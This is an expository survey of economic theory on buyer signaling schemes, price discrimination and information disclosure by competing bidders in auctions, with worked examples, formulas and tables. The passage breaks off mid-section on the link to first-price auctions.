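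Some points in the triangle can be reached only if the seller randomizes her price. In the two-value example with a prior of 3/4, she earns 1 at either price. For her to earn 1 while the buyer gets 3/8, her belief must stay at 3/4, because any scheme that moves it to both sides of 3/4 raises her revenue. At that belief, a price of 1 leaves the buyer 3/4 and a price of 4 leaves him nothing, so she must charge each with probability 1/2. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects the 2015 article's claim that one fixed price per segment is always enough. That claim is false under the article's own definition of a segmentation, but the triangle result still holds because the proof allows random prices.

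### One buyer or a crowd

Bergemann and colleagues studied a monopolist with many customers, each with a fixed value. The prior gives the share of customers with each value, and each signal corresponds to a market segment, such as an age group. The seller sets a price for each segment, which economists call third-degree price discrimination. The mathematics is the same as for a single buyer, with the customers' total surplus in place of the buyer's expected profit.

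A seller faces 600 customers, half with value 1 and half with value 4. If she charges everyone 4, she earns 1,200. Suppose instead that one segment contains all 300 customers with value 1 and 100 of those with value 4. The seller charges a price of 1 in that segment and 4 to the other 200 customers. She still earns 1,200, and the customers gain 300 in total.

In 1920, Pigou studied a market of two segments with linear demand and found that charging them separate prices reduces welfare. The triangle theorem implies that the effect of price discrimination on welfare depends on how the seller's information divides the market.

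The two readings differ in who bears the risk. A lone buyer with value 4 sends "high" two times in three, and he accepts this in advance because it raises his average profit at that value from 0 to 1. In the crowd, 200 customers pay 4 while 100 identical customers pay 1. None is worse off than before, but a customer who knew his value would not volunteer for the expensive segment. Bergemann and colleagues point out that he would have reason to misreport his value even to a data company trying to help customers.

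### A formula for continuous values

Shen, Tang and Zeng (2018), in *A Closed-Form Characterization of Buyer Signaling Schemes in Monopoly Pricing*, give an optimal scheme for a buyer with continuous values. They use the revenue function R(v) = v(1 − F(v)), the seller's expected revenue at price v, where F is the prior distribution. Revenue at a fixed price is linear in the probabilities, so splitting the prior into posteriors is equivalent to splitting R into posterior revenue functions whose average, weighted by the signal probabilities, is R.

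Let r\* be the price that maximises R, and label each signal by the price t that the seller will ask after it. The buyer wants two things. He always wants to buy, so t must be the lowest value the posterior allows. He also wants her revenue to stay at R(r\*) on average, so after every signal she must be indifferent between t and r\*. This fixes most of the posterior revenue function R(v | t):

- Up to t it equals v, because the buyer accepts any price that low.
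- From t to r\* it stays flat at t. Economists call such a distribution an equal-revenue distribution.
- Above r\* it copies the shape of the prior revenue function, scaled to start from t, so it equals t·R(v)/R(r\*).

How often each signal arrives then follows from the averaging condition. If p(t) is the density of signal t and v̲ is the lowest possible value, then for v below r\*

$$R(v) = \int_{\underline v}^{v} t\,p(t)\,dt + v\int_{v}^{r^*} p(t)\,dt .$$

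The first integral covers the signals below v, after which price v earns t, and the second covers those above v, after which it earns v. Differentiating once gives R′(v) = ∫ p(t) dt from v to r\*, and differentiating again gives p(t) = −R″(t). This is a valid density only if R is concave below r\*. Where it isn't, Shen and colleagues iron R as Myerson ironed virtual values. They replace R with the smallest concave function above it, leave out the signals in the ironed stretches and rescale the rest.

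Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Then R(v) = v(1 − v), r\* is 1/2, and p(t) = 2 for t between 0 and 1/2. After signal t, the chance that the value exceeds v is

$$1-F(v\mid t)=\begin{cases}1 & v\le t\\[2pt] t/v & t<v\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 4t(1-v) & v>\tfrac12 .\end{cases}$$

These posteriors average to the prior. For v below 1/2, signals above v contribute 2(1/2 − v), and signals below v contribute the integral of 2t/v from 0 to v, which is v. The sum is 1 − v, which matches the prior. For v above 1/2, the integral of 8t(1 − v) from 0 to 1/2 is also 1 − v.

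The seller earns t after signal t, which averages to 1/4, the same as she earns without signals. The buyer always gets the item, so his expected payoff is his expected value minus her revenue, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 without signals.

The buyer commits to a scheme in which, if his value is v, signal t has density 2t/m², where m is the smaller of v and 1/2. He can implement it by drawing two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and m and announcing the larger one. The seller will charge him that number, which is 2m/3 on average. A buyer with a value below 1/2 would get nothing without the scheme, and with it he keeps a third of his value on average. A buyer with a value above 1/2 pays 1/3 on average instead of 1/2.

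Shen and colleagues reach the same maximum in their 2019 paper using virtual values. A lone buyer wins whenever his virtual value is not negative, and he keeps more of his value when it is lower, so he would like it to be zero whatever his value. The averaging inequality of the previous section allows this only where his virtual value under the prior is zero or less, because elsewhere the average can't drop below the prior level. The best posteriors therefore all share one virtual value function, which is zero below r\* and equal to the prior one above it. In the uniform case it is zero up to 1/2 and 2v − 1 above that. Their proof covers posteriors that need no ironing.

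Other schemes do equally well. Bergemann and colleagues had already given one in closed form for continuous values, in which the posterior for price p is a lump of probability at p plus a scaled-down copy of the prior above it. In the uniform case, the lump is (1 − 2p)², and the chance that the value exceeds any higher v is 4p(1 − v). The seller is then indifferent only between p and 1/2. The buyer and seller still get 1/4 each on average, but the buyer's gain at each value is different.

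The lower corner of the triangle, where the seller earns 1/4 and the buyer nothing, also has a formula. Signals t run from 1/2 to 1 with density 8t − 4. The posterior matches the prior below 1/2, follows an equal-revenue distribution from 1/2 to t, and has a lump at t, the price the seller charges. (The example printed in the 2018 paper repeats the signal range and density of the buyer's best scheme, which don't fit here.)

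### When the signal cannot involve chance

A buyer may be unable to use random signals, because nobody can check afterwards whether he drew them honestly. *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) requires each value to produce only one signal, so anyone who later learns the buyer's value can tell whether he sent the signal assigned to it.

In the running example, this restriction removes all the buyer's profit. If the values 1 and 4 share a signal, the seller asks for 4, and if they have different signals, she knows his value. But with a continuous range of values, Glode and colleagues find that the buyer always gains if trade would otherwise sometimes fail. Suppose that after some signal the seller asks for a price p that is above some of the buyer's possible values. The buyer can give those values a new signal of their own. After the old signal, the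 seller still asks for p, because removing values below p doesn't change which price is best. After the new signal, she must ask for less than p, since the buyer would never buy at p. The buyer now makes a profit at some values where he used to walk away, and the price never rises. The best scheme therefore leaves no beneficial trade undone. It also can't reveal everything, since full disclosure leaves the buyer with no profit.

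When the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1], his best scheme among those that divide values into intervals has cuts at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It extends the high/low test of the previous section, which reveals only whether the value is above 1/2. Under that test, the seller asks for 1/2 or 1/4, so a buyer with a value below 1/4 does not buy. Adding a cut at 1/4 leads the seller to lower the price for these values, and repeating this for the values still unserved gives the remaining cuts. The seller then always asks for the lower end of the interval, and the buyer's expected profit is 1/6.

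| Scheme, values uniform on [0, 1] | Buyer | Seller | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| One cut at 1/2 | 5/32 | 5/16 | 1/32 |
| Cuts at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Random signals, best for the buyer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Splitting the buyer's range of values once raises his profit by a quarter, from 1/8 to 5/32. Shen and colleagues (2018) report this as a 12.5% gain because they take his starting profit to be 1/4.

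Random signals let the buyer keep all the gains from the extra trade. With interval signals he has to share those gains with the seller, because an interval can't combine a few high values with many low ones. Glode and colleagues solve for the best scheme only among interval schemes. Without that restriction, a buyer with continuous values could use a distant decimal digit of his value in place of a coin toss, and his profit could come arbitrarily close to 1/4.

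### Budgets, deadlines and quantities

The buyer can still reach their best corner of the triangle in some richer settings. *Optimal Price Discrimination for Randomized Mechanisms* (Ko and Munagala, 2022) shows this when there is a publicly known cap on the price and, separately, when the buyer has a private deadline for delivery. In both cases the seller's best mechanism may be a lottery, where the buyer pays for a chance of getting the item. There is still a scheme under which the seller always sells at a posted price and earns no more than she did without signals.

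The construction removes probability from the prior in small pieces, and each piece becomes a signal. The seller's best mechanism for each piece must sell to every buyer type in it, and the revenue from the piece must equal the amount by which removing it lowers her best revenue from what remains. If both conditions hold until nothing is left, the revenues from the pieces add up to her original revenue, and the buyer keeps the rest of the surplus.

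The result does not hold when the buyer has a private budget that may be lower than his value. Ko and Munagala give an example with two values and two budgets in which any scheme that always leads to a sale gives the seller nearly all the surplus.

It also breaks down when the seller can offer different quantities. Bergemann and colleagues study buyers who value a quantity q at v√q, where v is 1 or 2, and a seller whose cost is 1/2 per unit. She can offer a small package to low-value buyers and a large one to high-value buyers. If more than two thirds of the buyers have the low value, any information about them raises her profit and lowers their surplus. With a single item, the seller switches from turning low-value buyers away to serving them fully once she believes low values are likely enough, and the buyer exploits that switch. With quantities, she enlarges the small package gradually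 as low values become more likely, so the buyer has no sudden switch to exploit.

### Choosing what to learn, or what to value

Researchers have also studied buyers who influence the seller's price without sending her any signal. In Roesler and Szentes (2017), the buyer chooses what he learns about his own value. The seller knows how he investigates but not what he finds. According to Glode and colleagues' summary of the result, he does best to limit what he learns, so that she has no reason to set a price too high for him to buy.

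Suppose again that the value is 1 or 4 with equal chance, for an average of 2.5. If the buyer learns nothing, the seller charges 2.5. If he learns everything, the seller charges 4. With partial information, the buyer's estimate of the value can have any distribution between 1 and 4 that averages 2.5. If the seller's best revenue is r, the chance that the estimate is at least p can't exceed r/p, so the average estimate is at most r + r ln(4/r). Since that average is 2.5, r must be at least about 1.08. An equal-revenue distribution from 1.08 to 4 achieves this minimum. The seller then charges 1.08 and always sells, and the buyer's expected profit is 1.42, nearly three times what he gets from the best signaling scheme.

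Condorelli and Szentes (2020) let the buyer choose the distribution of his values itself. Shen, Tang and Zeng (2018), in *Buyer-Optimal Distribution*, solve the same problem with an advertising agency in mind that picks which advertisers to bring to a sale. The seller sees the distribution and sets a price. If values can be at most 1, a buyer who makes them all 1 pays 1 and gains nothing. If the seller's price is p and he always buys, the chance that his value is at least v can't exceed p/v, or she would charge v instead. His profit is then at most

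$$\int_p^1 \frac{p}{v}\,dv = -p\ln p,$$

which is largest at p = 1/e. His best choice is an equal-revenue distribution that starts at 1/e and has a lump of 1/e at the top. He and the seller each expect 1/e, about 0.37.

The table compares the three problems for a highest value of 4.

| What the buyer chooses | What stays fixed | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller learns about his value | Value 1 or 4, equal chance | 0.50 | 2.00 |
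| What he learns about his own value | Value 1 or 4, equal chance | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| The distribution of his values | No value above 4 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

*The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (2026) studies which pairs of payoffs are possible when only the range of values is known. The possible pairs are the union of the triangles for every distribution on that range. Buyers' surplus never exceeds the highest value divided by e, whatever the distribution and whatever the seller learns. If values can lie anywhere in a continuous range, the outer edge of the union can be reached without signals. With finitely many possible values, the edge is made of straight pieces, and reaching a point between the ends of a piece takes two signals. If only the values 1 and 4 are possible, the edge runs from revenue 1 and profit 3/4 to revenue 4 and profit 0. The running example's outcome,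 revenue 2 and profit 1/2, lies on this edge, and the beliefs after "pooled" and "high" are the distributions at the edge's two ends.

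## Why do competing bidders reveal more than a lone buyer would?

A lone buyer's best scheme makes the seller just willing to lower her price, and he keeps all the surplus from the extra sales. With a second bidder, that scheme fails because a rival who discloses slightly more gets the low price instead. Terstiege and Wasser studied this competition in a model that differs from the single-buyer problem only in the number of bidders, so competition alone accounts for any difference in the outcome.

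### The game

An auctioneer sells an item to two or more bidders. Each bidder's value is drawn independently from a finite set of positive numbers, and the sets and probabilities may differ between bidders. In stage one, the bidders simultaneously choose their signaling schemes before learning their values. In stage two, each bidder learns his value, everyone sees the signals, and the auctioneer chooses the auction with the highest expected revenue given her posteriors.

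Terstiege and Wasser look for subgame-perfect Nash equilibria. In these equilibria, the auctioneer plans a revenue-maximizing auction for every combination of posteriors, including those that the bidders' current schemes never produce, and no bidder can raise his expected profit by switching to another scheme. A bidder who considers switching therefore expects her to respond with her best auction, and she can't deter him by threatening one that earns her less.

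Sometimes the seller has several optimal auctions, because two virtual values tie or the highest one is zero. Each way of settling these cases creates a different game among the bidders, which Terstiege and Wasser call a disclosure game. Their revenue result holds for all these games.

### Two bidders with values 1 or 4

Suppose two bidders each have value 1 or 4 with equal probability. Without signals, the auctioneer asks both for 4, sells unless both values are 1, and earns 3 on average. The bidders earn nothing.

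Let x₁ and x₂ be her posterior probabilities that the first and second bidder's values are 1. If both are below 3/4, she asks both bidders for 4. If x₁ is at least 3/4 and higher than x₂, she offers the item to the second bidder at 4 and, if he refuses, sells it to the first at 1. The first bidder then profits by 3 when his value is 4 and his rival's is 1, so he expects

$$3\,x_2\,(1-x_1).$$

The second bidder's expected payoff is zero. If x₁ and x₂ are equal and at least 3/4, the seller tosses a coin to decide who gets the low price, and each bidder expects half this amount.

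Suppose both bidders use the lone buyer's best scheme, so that "pooled" raises the seller's belief to 3/4. Each sends "pooled" four times in nine, a coin toss decides between them, and each expects a profit of 1/8. If the first bidder then reveals a few more of his 4s, his "pooled" raises her belief to 0.76. That alone would lower his profit slightly, since he sends "pooled" less often and keeps less when he does, but he no longer depends on the coin toss. His expected profit rises to 0.237, and his rival's falls to zero.

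The rival can respond by aiming for 0.77, and so on. If both bidders aim for the same belief x, each expects a payoff of 3(1 − x)/(8x), and either can nearly double that by aiming slightly higher, so no common belief below 1 is stable.

Drawing the belief at random doesn't help either. Suppose the lowest belief above 0 that either bidder ever induces is below 1. A bidder who induces it can profit only against a rival with a lower belief, which must be 0. But then the auctioneer knows that the rival's value is 4 and can sell to him at 4. So this belief earns the bidder nothing, and he should replace it with a higher one.

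That leaves full disclosure. If a bidder's rival reveals everything, the auctioneer can always sell to the rival at his full value, which is at least 1, so she has no reason to offer the bidder a price below 4. The bidder then earns zero profit whatever he does, so he is indifferent between revealing everything and any other scheme. But if he sometimes hid that his value was 4, his rival could profit by doing the same, and the competition would start again.

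| What the bidders do | Auctioneer | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both use the lone buyer's scheme | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First bidder raises "pooled" to 0.76 | 3.013 | 0.237 | 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3.25 | 0 | 0 |

The additional revenue of 0.25 comes from sales at a price of 1 when both bidders have value 1. A lone buyer keeps the gain from such sales, but here the auctioneer takes all of it.

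Terstiege and Wasser's example uses the same values, but each bidder's value is 1 with probability 3/4. Revenue rises from 28/16 to 37/16, or by about 32 percent. In this example and the previous one, the auctioneer can leave the bidders with nothing even without disclosure, so competition doesn't make them worse off. It can when the low value is more likely. If each value is 1 with probability 0.9, the auctioneer already sells to everyone without signals, and each bidder expects a profit of 0.135. Once both can commit to schemes, they again reveal everything, their profits fall to zero, and her revenue rises from 1.30 to 1.57. If only one of them could commit, he could nearly double his profit, so a power that benefits a single bidder can hurt the bidders when they all have it.

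With more than two bidders, it is enough for an equilibrium that two of them reveal everything. The others then earn nothing whichever scheme they choose, so they can choose any. The online appendix by Terstiege and Wasser proves there are no other equilibria when all bidders have the same two possible values.

### If the bidders could coordinate

Bidders would do better if they chose their schemes jointly. Terstiege and Wasser point out that in the example with equal chances, both would use the lone buyer's scheme. The auctioneer would still earn 3, and the bidders would share the 0.25.

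Competing bidders can't always do as well as a lone buyer, even when an intermediary coordinates their signals. Alijani and colleagues study an intermediary who knows all the bidders' values and sends one public signal. They compare the bidders' total profit with a benchmark in which the highest-value bidder always wins and the auctioneer earns only what she earned without signals. A lone buyer can always reach this benchmark, and an intermediary can reach it for any number of bidders who share the same two-value distribution. But if two bidders have different two-value distributions, sometimes no scheme gives them much more than half of it. In other cases, any scheme that always gives the item to the highest-value bidder takes away nearly all the profit the bidders would have made without signals.

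These limits come from the optimal auction itself. With one buyer, the auctioneer only sets a price, but with several, a tiny change in her beliefs can change who gets the low price, so the bidders' total profit can jump. Competition adds to this problem, because each bidder wants to cause such a jump in his own favour.

### Two ways to disclose a little more

For the general case, Terstiege and Wasser return to a bidder who adds a signal that sometimes reveals that his value is above a cutoff. Virtual values stay the same for values above the cutoff, and they rise for values at or below it when the signal doesn't arrive. The whole proof relies on two versions of this step.

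The δ-extension removes negative virtual values. Suppose a bidder's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, so his virtual values are −1, 1 and 3. He adds a signal. When his value is above 1, the signal reveals this half the time.

- If the signal arrives, 2 and 3 remain equally likely, and their virtual values are still 1 and 3.
- If it doesn't, the three probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the virtual values become 0, 1 and 3.

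The auctioneer treats the values 2 and 3 as before in both cases, so the bidder loses nothing. She never sold to him at value 1, but now she is indifferent about it, and he gains if she sells. Some disclosure probability always makes her indifferent. With no extra disclosure, the virtual value at the cutoff is negative. With full disclosure of whether his value is above the cutoff, the cutoff becomes the highest value still possible when the signal doesn't arrive, so its virtual value equals the value itself, which is positive. At some probability in between, the virtual value is zero. A bidder with several negative virtual values repeats the step. For a lone buyer with value 1 or 4, the δ-extension of silence is his best scheme.

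The ε-extension lets a bidder win ties. Whenever his value is the highest that the auctioneer thinks possible, he reveals it with a small probability ε. In the example, this raises the virtual values of 0 and 1 to ε/2 and 1 + ε and leaves the top one unchanged. The bidder now wins every tie that he used to win only by chance, and the auctioneer always wants to sell to him where she used to be indifferent. He loses his information rent whenever he reveals his value, but the expected loss shrinks to zero with ε, while the gain from winning ties does not.

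Terstiege and Wasser prove that both steps also work for ironed virtual values. They use this to show that in every equilibrium, at least one bidder has only positive virtual values after every signal he sends, so the auctioneer always sells. If every bidder sometimes had a virtual value of zero or less, each could raise his negative ones to zero without lowering his payoff. When nobody's virtual value is above zero, the auctioneer either keeps the item or gives it to one of the bidders, so at most one bidder can be sure of getting it. Any other bidder could guarantee that he gets it by using an ε-extension, so his original scheme wasn't his best.

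The same argument can start from a lower bound above zero. The online appendix shows that in every equilibrium at least one bidder's virtual values never fall below the lowest value any bidder can have. If all the bidders have the same lowest possible value, at least two of them reveal it whenever they have it. A virtual value is below the value itself unless the auctioneer has ruled out every higher value, so a bidder with the lowest value can reach this bound only by revealing it. With two possible values, a bidder who always reveals the low one also reveals the high one, and full disclosure follows.

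### Why an equilibrium exists

Proofs that a game has an equilibrium usually require that small changes in strategies cause only small changes in each player's payoff. Here, raising a belief from 0.75 to 0.76 nearly doubles a bidder's profit. Terstiege and Wasser therefore use a theorem that Philip Reny proved in 1999 for games with such jumps.

Reny's theorem requires a property called better-reply security. The property concerns any sequence of scheme combinations that converges to a limit while the bidders' profits also converge. If the limiting schemes are not an equilibrium, at least one bidder must have a scheme that earns him more than the limit of his profits, even if his rivals change their schemes slightly.

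The example with values 1 and 4 shows why this is plausible. Suppose the second bidder's "pooled" signal induces a belief of 0.75, while the first bidder's induces beliefs that fall towards 0.75 from above. The first bidder's profit approaches 0.25, and the second bidder's stays at zero. At the limit, they tie and earn 0.125 each. This is not an equilibrium. The second bidder, whose limiting profit is zero, can earn nearly 0.25 by inducing a belief slightly above 0.75. He still earns about that much if the first bidder's belief moves by less than this margin.

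For the general proof, Terstiege and Wasser choose a rule under which the auctioneer sells even when the highest virtual value is zero, and breaks ties in favour of bidders whose value is below the highest she thinks possible for them. This rule does not reduce her revenue, and it favours the bidders who care about winning, since a bidder with his highest possible value pays all of it and gains nothing. If a bidder's profits along a converging sequence of signaling schemes approach more than he earns at the limit, he must have won some ties more often along the sequence than at the limit. A rival in those ties must have won them less often, and that rival can win all of them with an ε-extension. To protect his profit against small changes in the others' schemes, a bidder can draw ε at random from a small interval, so that an exact tie has probability zero wherever it would matter to him.

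The proof therefore gives an equilibrium for one way of settling ties, and that is all that the existence of a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires.

### When the auctioneer gains

The revenue theorem requires only that every bidder's lowest possible value have an ironed virtual value of zero or less under the prior. The auctioneer's expected revenue is then strictly higher with disclosure than without it in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

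Under this condition, one optimal auction without disclosure has the seller keep the item when all the bidders have their lowest values. If she used it after every signal, she would earn the same on average as without disclosure. But after some signals, all the bidders may still have their lowest values, and refusing to sell then loses her money because in equilibrium one bidder always has positive virtual values. An auction that always sells earns her more after those signals and no less after the others.

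The condition fails if even one bidder has a positive virtual value at his lowest value, because the auctioneer then always sells even without disclosure. Her revenue still can't fall, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it rises. It does rise in every special case that Terstiege and Wasser solve, including those where the condition fails.

Terstiege and Wasser conclude that auctioneers may benefit from announcing an auction early and listening to what bidders disclose before they settle its rules. A rule that shields auctioneers from lobbying could therefore reduce their revenue. The US broadcast spectrum auction left time for such disclosure, since Congress mandated it in 2012 and the Federal Communications Commission finalized its design only in 2015. But the lobbying that Terstiege and Wasser describe before that auction was about whether to set aside spectrum for smaller carriers,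 which AT&T and Verizon opposed and Sprint and T-Mobile supported. Their model covers bidders disclosing their values, not lobbying for favourable rules.

### Three possible values

Full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium when two identical bidders have three possible values. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, and one bidder reveals everything. The other can reveal when his value is 1, but send the same signal when it is 2 and sometimes when it is 4. If that signal makes a value of 2 likely enough, he beats a rival with value 1 and pays 2, whether his own value is 2 or 4. He therefore gets a surplus of 2 when his value is 4.

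Suppose the auctioneer knows that a bidder's value is 2 or 4, and let y be her posterior probability that it is 2. The bidder's virtual value at 2 is 4 − 2/y. This has to be at least 1 to beat a rival whose value she knows to be 1, so y has to be at least 2/3. If both bidders always induced the same y, either could win all the ties by inducing a slightly higher one, so each bidder draws y at random.

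A bidder who induces y expects a profit of 2(1 − y)Q(y), where Q(y) is his chance of winning when his value is 2. He can change y by revealing more or fewer of his 4s, and a revealed 4 earns him nothing, so he is indifferent among choices of y only if his profit is proportional to y. Q(y) must then be proportional to y/(1 − y). At the lowest y, 2/3, he beats only rivals with value 1, so Q is 1/3. At the highest y, he also beats all rivals with value 2, so Q is 2/3. Since Q doubles, the odds y/(1 − y) must also double, from 2 to 4, and the highest y is 4/5. His profit at y is then y/3.

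In this equilibrium, each bidder always reveals a value of 1 and reveals a value of 4 about 65 percent of the time. Otherwise he draws a y between 2/3 and 4/5. Let the values in general be v₁ < v₂ < v₃ with probabilities ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃. The density of y is

$$\phi(y)=\frac{\kappa}{y(1-y)^2},\qquad \underline y=\frac{v_3-v_2}{v_3-v_1}\ \le\ y\ \le\ \bar y,$$

where κ makes the density add up to one. A bidder's total probability of having the value v₃ and revealing it is

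$$\pi_3=\rho_3-\rho_1\,\frac{v_2-v_1}{v_3-v_2}\,\ln\left(1+\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}\right),$$

or zero if this expression is negative. If π₃ is positive, each bidder's expected profit is (v₂ − v₁)ρ₁ρ₂, which is 1/9 in the example. If the highest value is rare enough, π₃ is zero and a bidder never reveals it for certain. The online appendix proves that there is no other equilibrium.

The highest-value bidder always wins here, and both bidders always make a profit because each sometimes faces a rival whose value the auctioneer knows to be 1. In the two-value case, no bidder can profit from such a rival, because the lower of a bidder's two possible values is never above 1.

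### Who gains and who gets the item

Bidders can gain or lose from disclosure. Suppose again that the values 1, 2 and v₃ are equally likely. Each bidder's equilibrium profit is then 1/9 for any v₃ above 2 + ln 2, or about 2.69. His profit without disclosure would depend on the reserve price.

| Highest value | Disclosure | Auctioneer | Each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 2.00 | 0.167 |
| 3 | Equilibrium | 2.22 | 0.111 |
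| 5 | None | 2.78 | 0 |
| 5 | Equilibrium | 3.33 | 0.111 |

Without signals, the auctioneer sets a reserve of 5 if the highest value is 5. The bidders earn nothing, and the item goes unsold four times in nine. Disclosure persuades her to sell to bidders with lower values too, and everyone gains. If the highest value is 3, she sets a reserve of 2 without signals, and a bidder with value 3 already makes a profit against a rival with value 2. Competition in disclosure then reduces that profit. The auctioneer's largest percentage gain in revenue is 25 percent, when the highest value is 4.

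One bidder can also gain while the other loses. In Terstiege and Wasser's example, the first bidder's value is 1 or 7/4 with equal probability, and the second's is 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. Without disclosure, the second bidder wins only when his value is 4, and he pays 4. Otherwise the first bidder wins and pays 1, so his expected profit is 1/4.

In equilibrium, the first bidder always reveals his value and earns nothing. The second reveals his value when it is 1 and half the time when it is 4, and pools the remaining 4s with his 2s. The posterior probability of a 2 in this pool is 2/3, so his virtual value at 2 is 1. This ties with a first bidder whose value is 1, and the tie-breaking rule from the existence proof favours the second bidder. The second bidder's expected profit is 1/6, and the auctioneer's revenue rises from 2 to 2.25.

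When the first bidder's value is 7/4 and the second's is 2, the first bidder gets the item. The second bidder could prevent this by raising the probability of a 2 given his signal to 8/9, which would lift his virtual value to 7/4. But he would have to reveal a value of 4 so often that his expected profit would fall by half, to 1/12. So the auctioneer always sells the item, but sometimes to the bidder who values it less.

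### When rivals don't see the signals

In the cases so far, everyone sees every signal. European Union law requires something similar in public procurement, where an authority that consults one potential bidder must share the relevant information with the others. Terstiege and Wasser also consider private disclosure, where everyone knows which schemes the bidders have chosen, but only the bidder and the auctioneer see his signal. They allow for leaks too, where a bidder receives imperfect information about his rivals' signals.

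The auctioneer has more freedom when bidders can't see their rivals' signals. If all signals are public, each bidder must find it worthwhile to take part and report truthfully after every combination of signals, but if he can't see his rivals' signals, this has to hold only on average over the signals they might have sent. The auctioneer can still use any auction that works with public signals, so she can't do worse.

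The auctioneer can't do better either, because a bidder's virtual value depends only on her posterior about him, which he knows. The auction that gives the item to the bidder with the highest positive virtual value after each combination of signals also maximizes her average revenue over all combinations. The bidders' incentives to disclose, the equilibria, and the auctioneer's gain from disclosure are therefore the same as before. In this model, the European rule doesn't change revenue.

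In the proof, the auctioneer commits to one auction for each combination of signals before she sees them. If she chose the auction after seeing them, a bidder might learn something about his rivals from her choice. Terstiege and Wasser argue that this wouldn't matter, because what he learns about them doesn't affect what she can earn from him.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These equilibria depend on bidders committing before they know their values. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) gives some idea of what happens without that commitment. In its model, bidders know their values and send private cheap-talk messages to the seller, who then either holds an auction or takes an outside option, such as a negotiated sale to a known buyer. She loses the outside option if she holds the auction.

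Yan considers equilibria in which all bidders behave alike and those with higher values never send lower messages. Each bidder then effectively tells the seller only whether his value is above a threshold. The seller holds an auction only if every bidder reports a value above it. She always uses the same second-price auction, with the same reserve for everyone, so a bidder's message can't get him better terms than his rival.

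The optimal auction favors bidders who look weak, which drives disclosure in Terstiege and Wasser's model but discourages it here. Each bidder wants the seller to hear enough good news to hold the auction, but wants it to come from someone else, because she charges more to a bidder who looks strong. He admits to a high value only if there would be no auction otherwise. With two bidders, the seller does better if she promises in advance to hold only second-price auctions with a common reserve. For some values of the outside option, she then earns as much as she would with full commitment. The comparison with Terstiege and Wasser isn't a clean test of commitment, because their auctioneer has no outside option to give up, but it suggests that what competing bidders reveal depends heavily on whether they are bound to a signaling scheme.

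The auctioneer cannot commit to anything before the signals arrive. An earlier commitment would let her take the whole surplus. With two possible values, she already gets all of it. When the values are 1, 2 and 4, she would gain the 2/9 that the bidders keep, about 8 percent of her revenue. In the example with unequal bidders, she would gain about 9 percent, partly because the item would always go to the bidder who values it most. Terstiege and Wasser add that information about values is often confidential, so demanding more than bidders volunteer could keep them away.

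In *Robust Design of Persuasion Games*, Gao and Luo (2023) let the receiver announce how she will respond to each scheme and signal before the senders choose their schemes. They show that she loses nothing by considering only rules that make the senders choose the most informative schemes. They also require the outcome to be the same for every prior, a requirement Terstiege and Wasser do not impose.

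Finally, Terstiege and Wasser assume that each bidder has finitely many possible values, because the posteriors are then finite too, and optimal auctions for arbitrary distributions are much harder to work with. They argue that the auctioneer's gain doesn't depend on this assumption. The gain comes from what happens at ties, and the priors may differ so much between bidders that ties never occur until the bidders' own schemes create them. With continuous values, the ε-extension would still need to change, because it reveals a bidder's highest value, and no single value would have a positive probability. The bidder would instead have to reveal that his value lies in a small range at the top.

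## What do equilibrium schemes look like when values are continuous?

Two bidders with the same two possible values reveal everything in equilibrium, and with three possible values each has to draw the auctioneer's belief at random. When values can lie anywhere in a range, bidders compete more gradually. Shen and colleagues solve this case for values drawn independently from the same distribution with a density. The order of moves is as before. The prior is regular, and bidders may only use schemes with regular posteriors, so no ironing is needed.

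### One virtual value for each value

In general, a bidder's virtual value depends on his signal as well as his value. Shen and colleagues study schemes they call virtually identical, in which each value v has the same virtual value ψ(v) under every posterior that contains v. Silence is one such scheme, with ψ(v) equal to the prior virtual value φ(v). Full disclosure is another, with ψ(v) = v. The lone buyer's best scheme for uniform values is also virtually identical, with ψ(v) equal to 0 for v up to 1/2 and 2v − 1 above that.

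Once a bidder has picked ψ, the posteriors follow almost automatically. The definition of a virtual value, rearranged, gives for every v that signal t leaves possible

$$1-F(v\mid t) = \big(v-\psi(v)\big)\,f(v\mid t).$$

So as v rises, the chance that the value exceeds v shrinks at the proportional rate 1/(v − ψ(v)), and this rate is the same after every signal. Posteriors can differ only in where they start. Shen and colleagues therefore label each signal t by the lowest value it leaves possible, and for v above t

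$$1-F(v\mid t)=\exp\left(-\int_t^v \frac{ds}{s-\psi(s)}\right).$$

To find how often each signal arrives, average the rearranged equation over the signals up to v. The left side becomes the chance that the signal is at most v and the value is above v. The right side becomes (v − ψ(v))f(v), because the posterior densities average to the prior density. If the value itself is at most v, the signal must be too, since a signal never exceeds the value behind it. Adding the two cases gives

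$$\Pr(t\le v) = F(v) + f(v)\,\big(v-\psi(v)\big).$$

A cumulative probability cannot fall as v rises, so the right side cannot fall either, which is the feasibility condition. Shen and colleagues prove that a continuous, increasing ψ that satisfies this condition can be implemented if ψ(v) is at least φ(v) and is below v except at the highest value, where it equals v. The lower limit follows from the averaging inequality, by which a bidder's virtual values cannot average less than his prior virtual value. Wherever ψ equals φ, the right side is 1, so no signal starts there.

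### The link to first-price auctions

A bidder's expected profit is his value minus his virtual value, counted when he wins. Let y(Φ) be his chance of winning with virtual value Φ, averaged over his rivals' values and signals. Under a virtually identical scheme, the signal drops out of this calculation, and his expected profit is

$$\int f(v)\;y\big(\psi(v)\big)\,\big(v-\psi(v)\big)\,dv .$$

Now suppose the same bidders took part in a first-price auction and each bid ψ(v) when his value was v. The highest ψ would win, the winner would keep v − ψ(v), and each bidder's expected profit would be the same integral.

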